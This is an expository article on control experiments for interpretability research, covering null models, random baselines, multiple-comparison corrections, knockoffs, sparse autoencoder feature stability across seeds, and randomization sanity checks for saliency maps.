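# Cheap control experiments for testing interpretability hypotheses

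## What a control experiment is and why interpretability needs one

A control experiment repeats an experiment with one ingredient removed and everything else unchanged. If the result still appears, that ingredient did not cause it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, and they make claims such as "this part of the model represents anger" or "these components do the arithmetic". A control for such a claim often repeats the same analysis on something random, such as an untrained network. Sometimes the results are much the same, which casts doubt on the claim.

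### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

A much-cited example comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon into a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which neuroscientists treat as a sign of nerve activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person must have felt. The fish saw 48 photographs in 5.8 minutes according to the journal version, or 15 in 5.5 minutes according to the original conference poster, but this discrepancy does not affect the result.

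They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests (p < 0.001). Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed. Several of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity, and the journal version also reports a smaller active region in the spinal column.

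Bennett and colleagues had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. A threshold of one in a thousand makes a false positive unlikely in a single test, but over 8,064 tests, about eight should pass by chance. When they reran the comparison with two standard corrections, no active voxels remained, even after they loosened the corrected threshold to 0.25.

Neuroscientists did skip this step. Bennett and colleagues reviewed five journals from 2008, and by their counts, 143 of 490 fMRI studies did not use a correction. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not used one either. Many people relied instead on a strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size, but the paper cites simulations in which such a rule found clusters in pure noise almost every time. Science News' *Trawling the brain* quotes MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calling it "a dirty little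 secret" that many published findings were unlikely to replicate.

The control here is the fish, not the statistical correction. The effect cannot exist in the fish, which goes through the same scanner and software as a living person. Its positive result shows that the procedure can produce one without a working brain in the scanner, so a positive result from the same procedure in a person is weak evidence of brain activity. This does not prove any particular human study wrong. The scan took about six minutes.

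Scientists used controls long before they called them that. In the seventeenth century, the Italian naturalist Francesco Redi put meat and fish into flasks, sealed some and left others open. Maggots appeared only in the open flasks, so he concluded that they came from the eggs of flies and not from the meat. Schickore (2024), in *Controlled Experiments*, suggests that an intervention without a control is arguably not a genuine experiment. But a control rests on assumptions. In the eighteenth century, John Needham heated mutton gravy, corked it tightly, still found it teeming with life and concluded that life could arise from dead matter. Lazzaro Spallanzani then heated his infusions for longer and melted the necks of the flasks shut, and little or nothing grew. Needham had run a control, but he had wrongly assumed that the heat killed everything in the gravy and that the cork kept everything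 else out.

### What interpretability researchers claim

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its *activation*, and each position in the list is a *neuron*. The simplest interpretability claims are directly about activations, such as "at this layer, angry reviews and happy reviews produce different activations".

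A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If it predicts well, the researcher may claim that "layer six encodes sentiment". This means the information can be read from that layer, but the network may not use it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, and it can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a *feature*, and also use the word more loosely for any direction they take to stand for a concept. A typical claim is that a particular direction stands for sentiment.

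Two further kinds of claim are about causes. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular task, such as predicting which name comes next in a sentence. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. It supports claims like "this direction controls politeness, because the model becomes politer when we add it".

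### One claim and its controls

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model. She looks at the twenty passages where one feature is most active, finds that eighteen are in French, and claims the feature detects French text.

The *null hypothesis* is the uninteresting explanation that the researcher has to rule out. Here, it is that the feature's value is unrelated to whether a passage is French. To test it, she needs to know what her analysis would give if it were true, so she builds a *null model*, a version of the data, the network or the method in which she has deliberately destroyed the structure. She could shuffle the labels, so that "French" and "English" are assigned to passages at random, and recompute the score. Or she could replace the language model's learned weights with random numbers, train a new SAE on the randomized model, and look for French features in that SAE.

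The first null model, shuffling the labels, shows what results chance alone can produce. The second, randomising the weights, shows what results differences in the text can produce without any learning, since French passages contain different words from English ones and will produce different activations even in an untrained network. A feature can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

A *random baseline* is the score that she gets when she swaps the learned or selected part of her method for a random one. She might draw random directions in the same activation space and measure how well each one separates French from English. If her feature sorts 95 percent of passages correctly, that sounds impressive next to a baseline of 50 percent and much less so next to 90. (If she picked her feature as the best of thousands, she should compare it with the best of equally many random directions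 and not with a typical one.)

A *positive control* checks for the opposite failure, missing an effect that exists. She plants a known effect, for instance by adding a fixed pattern to the activations of every French passage, and sees whether her analysis finds it. If it doesn't, a negative result on the real feature is very weak evidence that the feature is absent.

She commits a *false positive* if she accepts a link between the feature and French that was due to chance, and a *false negative* if she dismisses a feature that does track French, perhaps because she tried it on only ten short passages. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there, and a test on ten short passages has low power.

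### Why interpretability is so exposed

We can count an image classifier's mistakes by checking its outputs against the correct labels, but there is rarely such an answer key for explanations of what happens inside a network. Nobody has a list of what each direction in a language model represents, so a wrong explanation is hard to detect. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a deeper problem, because for many of the questions researchers commonly ask, several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. In those cases the data cannot single out one explanation, and adding a random baseline would not change that.

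An SAE dictionary can also hold tens of thousands of features or more, and a researcher who looks through enough of them will find some that seem meaningful.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a position paper for a 2020 workshop, Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field's main obstacle was a shortage of hypotheses that could turn out false, including statements of what a null outcome would look like. They thought images made the problem worse, because a vivid image gives a feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful to the network. People are good at finding meaning, so a researcher who inspects images by eye can end up treating them as a Rorschach test. Morcos and Leavitt borrow an example from Huszár of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the image that excites this neuron most may return a plain grey square, which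 looks nothing like the static.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported finding a "sentiment neuron", a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict product reviews one character at a time. Donnelly and Roegiest later disabled that neuron, and the network went on detecting and labelling sentiment almost as before. The network did not depend on the neuron, even though the neuron may well have tracked sentiment.

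Disabling a neuron is also an imperfect test. Morcos and Leavitt point out that it can't show whether the network needed to learn that kind of neuron at all. In separate work, they trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. The networks mostly did as well without these selective neurons, and some did better. However, Dalvi and colleagues found that disabling neurons selective for linguistic properties did more harm than disabling less selective ones.

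The two authors show what they want instead by tightening one hypothesis in four stages. The first version holds that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, since nobody can say what would count as their not being the foundation. The second predicts that selective neurons exist, which is testable but tells us little, because some will exist by chance and the hypothesis sets no threshold above chance. The third predicts that accuracy will fall when the researcher disables them. The fourth and strongest predicts that accuracy will fall on inputs that contain the property in question, and that it will fall further the more selective the disabled neuron is. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads the property over many neurons. If it does, removing a direction that combines those neurons should reduce accuracy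 more than removing single neurons.

For the French feature, most of the gain comes at the third stage, where "we found a French feature" becomes "without this feature the model gets worse at French", a claim that a test could show to be false.

### The case for running the control first

Proponents of control experiments argue mainly that they take little work. Méloux and colleagues think the obvious check is to randomise the weights of the same architecture and analyse it with the same method, for which the researcher already has the code. Morcos and Leavitt make a similar point about saliency maps, the heatmaps that highlight which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. They note that most of one influential critique of those maps needed only randomisation and a simple rank correlation.

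Méloux and colleagues give a small demonstration with BERT, a widely used language model. They randomised all of its weights, which erased everything it had learned, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main axes along which its activations varied still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

The dead salmon's voxels held only noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons made the finding disappear. A random network's activations still depend on its input. When a BERT with random weights processes a review, the word "awful" produces different activations from the word "lovely", and a probe can use that difference. Correcting for multiple comparisons will not remove this effect, and more data will only make it look more certain. The researcher has to measure how well the probe does on random networks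 as a baseline and check whether it does better on the trained one.

The paper turns that into a test. Run the analysis on B randomised networks, count the number b that score at least as well as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 1,000 review sentences and 20 randomised networks, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) also lost most of their apparent success, but the middle layers still beat the random networks, so the control does not reject everything.

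With only twenty random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a single match raises p to about 0.095. The later layers of BERT did diverge from the random networks on sentiment, so some of those negative results could be false negatives that would disappear with a few hundred random networks.

A control takes effort, but so does whatever a group builds on an unchecked result, such as follow-up experiments, larger training runs, or perhaps a tool that monitors a mislabelled feature. That work can easily take months. Morcos and Leavitt say they want to prevent "misdirected effort", but neither they nor Méloux and colleagues estimate how much of it there has been. The amount of effort saved is therefore a judgement, and it also depends on how often a quick control ends a project that was worth continuing.

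Even advocates of random controls don't claim that passing them shows much. Méloux and colleagues call the correction of dead-salmon results "a very low bar". The French feature might outperform every random direction and every random network and still respond to accented letters in any language. Random controls can't reveal this, so the researcher also has to test the feature on Spanish text, which also has accented letters.

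## How searching many features turns noise into findings

The dead salmon's scan showed sixteen active voxels because the software tested thousands of them. An SAE likewise gives a researcher thousands of features to test, and she can work out in advance how good the best one would look by chance alone.

### A search through pure noise

Suppose a researcher has 200 texts, each labelled sarcastic or not, and an SAE with 24,576 features. For each feature, she computes the correlation between its activation and the label, a number from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose also that every feature is noise, unrelated to sarcasm and to every other feature.

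Her correlations will still not be exactly zero. With n texts, the correlation between noise and a label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.071 for 200 texts. A correlation reaches p < 0.05 when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, or beyond about ±0.14. By definition, one noise feature in twenty passes this threshold, so about 1,229 of her 24,576 features will appear significantly correlated with sarcasm.

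She probably wouldn't report them all, but would sort them by strength and read the top of the list, which looks much better. About one noise feature in 24,576 falls more than 4.1 standard deviations from zero, and the largest value is usually slightly higher, at about 4.2. Multiplying 4.2 by 0.071 gives the top entry a correlation of about 0.30. Twenty features in 24,576 exceed 3.35 standard deviations, so the twentieth entry has a correlation of about 0.24, and all twenty have p-values below 0.001.

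Then she collects 200 new texts and measures the same twenty features again. Because the features are noise, each correlation is a fresh draw from the same distribution around zero. The average absolute value of such a draw is 0.80 standard deviations, or about 0.06. About half of the correlations change sign.

Statisticians call this drop the *winner's curse*. A feature that ranks first among thousands was probably lucky on those texts, and the luck does not carry over to new ones. The curse also affects real features. If a feature's true correlation with sarcasm is 0.15, it enters this list only if its measured correlation is 0.24 or more, so the list overstates the correlation by at least 60 percent. Using more texts reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 2,000 texts, the best noise feature would reach only about 0.09, but 1,229 features would still pass p < 0.05.

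### Making the null search as widely as the claim

A researcher who knows about random baselines can still make this mistake. Suppose she scores 500 random directions and her best SAE feature beats them all. If the scores of random directions follow a normal distribution, the best of 500 is typically about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24,576 is about 4.0. (The earlier figure of 4.2 is higher because it also counted strong negative correlations.) So the best feature in an SAE full of noise would beat her baseline by about one standard deviation, because she searched 49 times as many features as random directions. A set of 500 random directions reaches 4.0 only about 1.6 percent of the time, so she would report a p-value of about 0.02 even though every feature was noise.

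A *search-matched null* removes this advantage. The procedure has five steps:

1. Count everything the search examined. If she tried three layers and two ways of scoring a feature, she searched 147,456 candidates and not 24,576.
2. Choose what to destroy. Shuffling the labels across the texts breaks any link between the features and sarcasm, but keeps the features and the correlations among them. If the claim is that the SAE's directions are special, replace them with equally many random directions, set to fire about as often as the real features do.
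3. Run the whole search on the null version, with the same filters and the same scoring, and keep the number that the real search would report. This may be the best score, the twentieth-best score or the count of features above a threshold.
4. Repeat this B times with fresh randomness.
5. Count the number b of null searches that did at least as well as the real one, and compute p from b and B as for the randomised networks.

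Repeating the search with shuffled labels takes very little computing because the researcher already has the activations. Each shuffle needs about five million multiplications, so a laptop can do a thousand shuffles in seconds. Random directions may take longer to score. If scoring 24,576 of them takes too long, she can compare the best of 500 randomly chosen real features with the best of 500 random directions. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't test the feature at the top of the full list.

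Sometimes a researcher can calculate the null distribution instead of simulating it. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) does this when searching models trained on tabular data for neurons that each respond to a single concept. One p-value measures how unusual a neuron's score is among all neurons for the same concept, and another measures how strongly the neuron prefers that concept to the others. The method takes the smaller of the two and corrects it for the number of tests. It assumes that neurons' scores are independent, which is a strong assumption because neurons in the same layer often respond to similar things. Simulating the null by shuffling labels does not require this assumption.

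### Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and knockoffs

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002. On 200 texts, a feature then needs a correlation of about 0.33 to pass, and the best noise feature, at 0.30, usually falls short. Bonferroni guarantees that the chance of even one false positive in the whole search is at most 5 percent, however the features are correlated with each other.

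Requiring a measured correlation of at least 0.33 also misses many real features. A feature with a true correlation of 0.25, which would be quite a good sarcasm detector, has only about one chance in nine of reaching that threshold on 200 texts. Fresh data helps more here than a cleverer formula. If the researcher searches on the first 200 texts and then tests only the top twenty features on 200 new texts, she has to correct for only twenty tests, and the threshold falls to about 0.21. The same feature, if it made the top twenty, would pass about seven times in ten.

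The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits their share. The researcher sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest and picks a target rate q, such as 0.1. She finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q/m, and accepts the features with the i smallest p-values. If all m features are noise, she will usually accept none of them, because the i-th smallest p-value is usually about i/m, which is ten times the cutoff when q is 0.1.

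The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the accepted features. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which applies the procedure to prompt edits, calls this criterion "substantially less conservative" than Bonferroni's, which is why researchers often use it in exploratory work. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the study, so the share of false positives in a particular list can exceed q. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter version allows arbitrary dependence.

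*Knockoffs* control the same rate in a different way, by giving each feature a fake rival. The researcher generates a random copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no link to the label beyond what the real features supply. She then fits one model to the originals and the copies together and subtracts the weight on the copy from the weight on the original, ignoring signs. The result is the feature's statistic W. If a feature is irrelevant, its copy is just as likely to win as the original, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features lie above t. The version called knockoff+ picks the smallest t for which

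(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and accepts every feature with W of at least t. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q, provided that the researcher has modelled the joint distribution of the features correctly.

### Are the features that knockoffs reject empty?

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The label was whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and ran the procedure on 4,096 sentences with q set to 0.1. The procedure selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158, and the formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

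Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of the examined features carry genuine information about sentiment and that the other 75 percent "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second conclusion does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries only among the features it selects. An unselected feature may carry genuine information but have an effect too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences.

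The published numbers allow a rough test of the claim. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or below. Irrelevant features are equally likely to fall on either side, so they can account for about 180 of the positive statistics at most. The other 150 or so probably come from features with some signal. The 129 selected features account for most of these, or about 116 if a tenth of the selected features are false discoveries. That leaves perhaps 20 to 40 features with some signal among the rejected ones. The sampling error on this estimate is about 19, so it is weak evidence on its own.

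If all the rejected features were irrelevant, their statistics would follow a symmetric distribution with its upper end cut off, so their mean should be below zero. Enkhbayar reports a mean of +0.011. The data therefore do not support calling all the rejected features noise, though many of them may well be irrelevant.

A feature with real information can also go unselected for other reasons. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information that the other features don't. If two features both track praise, the model may put all the weight on one of them, which makes the other look useless. Near-duplicates also weaken the knockoff construction that the study used, because they force every fake copy to resemble its original so closely that the originals can hardly outscore their copies. Finally, a feature unrelated to sentiment may still be a good detector of something else, such as French.

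The guarantee for the 129 selected features depends on an approximation. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features followed a bell curve, but SAE features are zero on most inputs and never negative. The study also used a single random seed, and another would select a somewhat different list. The 10 percent limit applies to the average share of false positives over repeated experiments, so more than 10 percent of these 129 could be false positives, although the paper encourages readers to say otherwise. The method is still a better starting point than picking features that look right, and repeating it with twenty seeds and held-out sentences would not take long.

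### What goes wrong with ranked lists

Most researchers name a neuron or feature only after reading the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the activations of a single neuron in BERT, or of a direction that combines several neurons, may appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something much more complex.

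Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English. The sentences that most activate a neuron might share one theme in a set of film reviews and a different one in an encyclopedia. A researcher with only one of these datasets would see a single clear concept and have no reason to doubt it. She needs a second dataset, since a correction for multiple comparisons would not help. She should also read the top sentences for some random directions to see how often those also share a theme.

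A ranking score can also favour a certain kind of feature regardless of meaning. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) reports two such failures in its own SAE experiment. When the researchers ranked features by how often they fired, the "most interpretable" features were active almost everywhere, and the top token (a word or piece of a word) of every one was "the". They then switched to *enrichment*, which is a token's frequency where the feature fires divided by its frequency in the whole text. This returned features whose top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to test.

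The second failure comes from how enrichment is calculated. A token's enrichment is its frequency where the feature fires divided by its frequency overall. Suppose a text has N tokens, a feature fires F times, and a rare token occurs c times, always where the feature fires. The token's enrichment is (c/F)/(c/N) = N/F, regardless of c. In a text of 50,000 tokens, a feature that fires five times gets an enrichment of 10,000 if one of those five tokens happens to appear nowhere else. With thousands of features to rank, such coincidences fill the top of the list. The researchers fixed this by scoring only tokens that occurred at least 60 times.

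### Null controls in the acceptance-guards study

That study examines "acceptance guards", the tests used to decide whether to accept a proposed discovery. It measures how often a test accepts candidates known to be empty, how often it accepts candidates known to be genuine, and how often an independent experiment supports the candidates it accepts.

The study first argues that null controls are necessary with an example from physics. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often require that the simplified variables' future values be predictable from their current ones. A "simplification" that sets every variable to zero trivially meets this requirement, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The other five were numerical failures. The study found a similar flaw in a test of whether a proposed mapping between two networks is correct. The test accepted a mapping if it reconstructed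 one network's activations well or if a common similarity score, CKA, was high. But CKA depends only on the two sets of activations, not on the mapping, so rotating the mapping at random left the score unchanged. On Pythia models, the test accepted 12 of 20 mappings that the researchers had deliberately broken. In both cases, one empty candidate was enough to show the problem, and more data would not have helped.

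In the SAE experiment, null controls were not sufficient. The researchers trained one SAE at each of four places in two Pythia models, with 6,144 or 8,192 features per SAE. They used 60 percent of 1,200 text sequences to train the SAE, 20 percent to choose each feature's concept, and 20 percent for the final test. The concept was the next token with the highest enrichment, and a feature passed if its enrichment exceeded 4. They also scored four null candidates in each SAE, and all 16 failed the test. The four candidates were a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, that feature's direction with noise added, and a feature that almost never fired.

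They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and removed each one's contribution while the model read the final part of the text. If a feature serves its concept, removing it should make the model worse at predicting that concept's token, and more so there than elsewhere. They also removed three control features for each selected feature, which fired about as often and as strongly but had other top tokens. Of the 600 selected features, 191 had concepts too rare in the final part and 4 had no suitable control. The removal test supported 45 percent of the remaining 405 features and 0.5 percent of the controls. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does, but removal did not support 55 percent of the tested features, even though the enrichment test had rejected every null.

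Some of that 55 percent could be due to weakness in the removal test. To check, the researchers built positive controls, which are directions that should directly affect the prediction of the concept. In the larger model, the controls often had the wrong effect, so they could not show whether the test worked there. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of the controls but supported only 40 percent of the enriched features. A weak test doesn't explain that gap very well, although the planted effects may have been easier to detect than real ones. When the researchers switched features on where they were normally inactive, they found support for 65 percent. Neither experiment supported 30 percent of the features, but the researchers do not conclude that those features do nothing.

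The null controls were also easy to beat, as the paper acknowledges. None of the 16 scored above 1.2, while the features the researchers used to build the noisy versions scored between 137 and 187. The controls were not search-matched, since each SAE had only four null candidates but thousands of real features. Three of the four counted as firing on any token whose activation pointed even slightly in their direction. Enrichment cannot exceed one divided by the firing rate, so a direction that fires on more than a quarter of tokens cannot reach 4, whatever it represents. Thousands of random directions, adjusted to fire as rarely as real features, would have been a harder test, and some of the features that passed might have failed it.

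The researchers fixed a written analysis plan on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls. That run gave 46 percent against 7 percent. After seeing the result, they changed several parts of the method, including how they defined a feature's concept. They disclose this, and the main finding is much the same in both versions, so it probably doesn't depend on the changes. The 45 percent would have been 31 percent if they had counted features that were too rare to test as failures.

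Most of those rare cases have the same cause. For 118 of the 191 features, which made up 118 of the 600 entries on the list, the concept was the token "send" in the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the part of the text used for choosing concepts, all in one article, and never in the final part. The problem was visible because the split kept each article within one part. A random split of sentences would have put "Townsend" in both parts, and the features would have appeared to replicate.

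### Checking a list by running the search again

The quickest check on a top-k list is to split the data in two, run the search on each half, and see how many features appear on both lists. The usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The result needs a chance level. If both lists are random choices of k features from d, each entry on one list has a k/d chance of being on the other, so they share k²/d features on average. Dividing by the size of the combined list gives an expected Jaccard index of about

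k / (2d − k).

Two random lists of 20 from 24,576 features have an expected Jaccard index of 0.0004. They share 0.016 features on average, so noise would produce a repeat only about once in sixty attempts. When the lists cover a larger share of the features, chance overlap can look like agreement. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) studied an SAE that adds random noise before it picks the 256 most active of its 2,048 features. Passing the same token through it twice gave an average Jaccard index of 0.109. That is about 50 shared features out of 256, compared with 32 expected by chance, or an index of 0.067.

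The formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to make the list, but some features fire far more often than others, and a score that favours them will select the same ones each time. The ranking that put "the" at the top would probably have replicated almost perfectly. To better estimate the overlap expected by chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels separately in each half, rerun both searches, and measure how much the resulting lists overlap.

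Low overlap between the two top-20 lists can also mislead. Splitting the 200 texts leaves 100 in each half, so a feature with a true correlation of 0.25 has about a 1 in 5 chance of making either list and about a 1 in 25 chance of making both. With so few texts, it is usually better to take the list from one half and test those features on the other.

Researchers can also retrain an SAE with a different *random seed*, the number that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using an SAE of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Only 30 percent of the features appeared under both seeds.

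Two SAEs store their features in different orders, so comparing them requires a rule for what counts as the same feature. Each feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for writing the reconstruction. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximise their total similarity, once using the reading directions and once using the writing directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their reading and their writing directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never come that close, so almost no features would count as shared by chance.

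In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) report that SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. When they trained nine such SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered it. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each token, overlapped less than the older kind that penalises activity.

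Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the feature fired with about 87 percent accuracy. The most similar feature from the other seed had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1. So a researcher who finds such a feature learns something about the text that activates it, but can't conclude that the model's activations divide up in exactly this way.

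Two papers examine when features reappear. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK-style SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2 percent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 28.9 percent after 50 million, although the SAE already reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features would reappear.

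These numbers depend heavily on the matching rule. At 5 million tokens, the reading and writing directions picked the same partner for 67 percent of features, but only 2.2 percent passed the strict threshold. Partly for this reason, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports average best similarity, the share of features with any match above 0.7, and the strict one-to-one count. The starting weights also need checking. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, and they suspect this explains why another group found good agreement between those SAEs.

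A feature that changes between seeds can still reflect real structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that such features tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. On this account, different seeds can produce different directions within the same subspace, so a claim about the subspace can hold even if a claim about one feature doesn't. The unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, so losing a particular one may not matter much.

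Training a second SAE takes far longer than shuffling labels, so it would be useful to predict from a single run which features will be stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this by combining six statistics. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks them correctly about 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for firing frequency alone. That is accurate enough to decide which features to check first, but not to replace the check.

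A researcher comparing two training methods across seeds also needs enough runs. Baker and Li trained each version 13 times, pooled the 26 results, and shuffled them between the two groups to see how often chance produced a difference at least as large as the one they observed. With n runs per group, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n. For three runs per group, that is 2/20, or 0.1, so the test cannot reach 0.05 however large the difference is. Four runs per group lower the minimum to about 0.03.

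## Running the same analysis on an untrained network

To find out whether a feature depends on anything the language model learned, a researcher has to run the same analysis on an untrained version of the model. Training a second SAE on the trained model only shows whether the feature depends on the SAE's starting weights.

A researcher can randomise the network's weights and keep the architecture, the texts and the method the same. If the output is much like the trained network's, she can't present the original result as evidence of what the network learned. She can also keep the inputs, randomise the labels, and train a network or a probe on them. Any result the method still produces then comes from the inputs, the architecture or the method itself.

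### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave this design its standard form in interpretability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested the heatmaps known as saliency maps. The simplest, the gradient map, shows how much the classifier's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Most of the others modify it. "Gradient times input" multiplies each value by the pixel's brightness, and integrated gradients does something similar but averages the gradients over a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting coarse map by the guided backpropagation map.

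For the parameter randomisation test, the researchers took Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, and randomised its weights block by block from output to input. After each step, they redrew every saliency map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the test on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. The guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not, even when none of the network's learned weights remained. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were more confusing. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But when they included the signs of the values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost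 as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps still highlighted the bird, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the class were now arbitrary.

For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of them right. The network could only do this by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. In their medical example, if a map looks the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it wasn't explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed in this test too. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but for a handwritten zero it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

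They also ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

Two small models show why saliency maps from an untrained network can still resemble the input image. The first is a linear classifier, f(x) = w · x. Its gradient map is w, so if the weights are random, the map is white noise. Multiplying that gradient by the input, pixel by pixel, gives the original image with noise over it, and black pixels stay black. The second model slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, that pattern is the same at every pixel, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so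 the edge shows up in the map even when the filter is random.

The conclusion is fairly narrow. Every explanation method ignores some changes to the network or the data, and a method is unsuitable for a task if it ignores something the task depends on. A developer looking for a fault in the weights cannot use a map that stays the same when the weights change. The same map might still help someone study the architecture.

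### When the randomisation test misleads

A method can also fail this test because of the task used rather than a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks in the original experiments introduced a form of confounding. They built simple tasks of their own and concluded that some of the earlier findings may be artefacts of the original tasks.

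A method that correctly reports which pixels matter can fail this test when the images are handwritten digits on a black background. Only the pixels in and around the digit vary much from image to image, so they drive the output of both a trained network and a random one, and the method would highlight the digit in both cases. A fairer test would use images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. A trained network should rely on that object, while nothing would make a random network depend on it more than on the other.

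Binder and colleagues criticised the block-by-block procedure in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). When a researcher randomises from the top down, the lower layers keep their learned weights until the end. A channel in those layers that is very active for a given image will probably have a large effect on the layers above, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original shape for most of the procedure, but the test counts this against it. A method that returned new random noise each time would get a perfect score, because its output would change completely at each step. This makes the test a poor way to rank methods.

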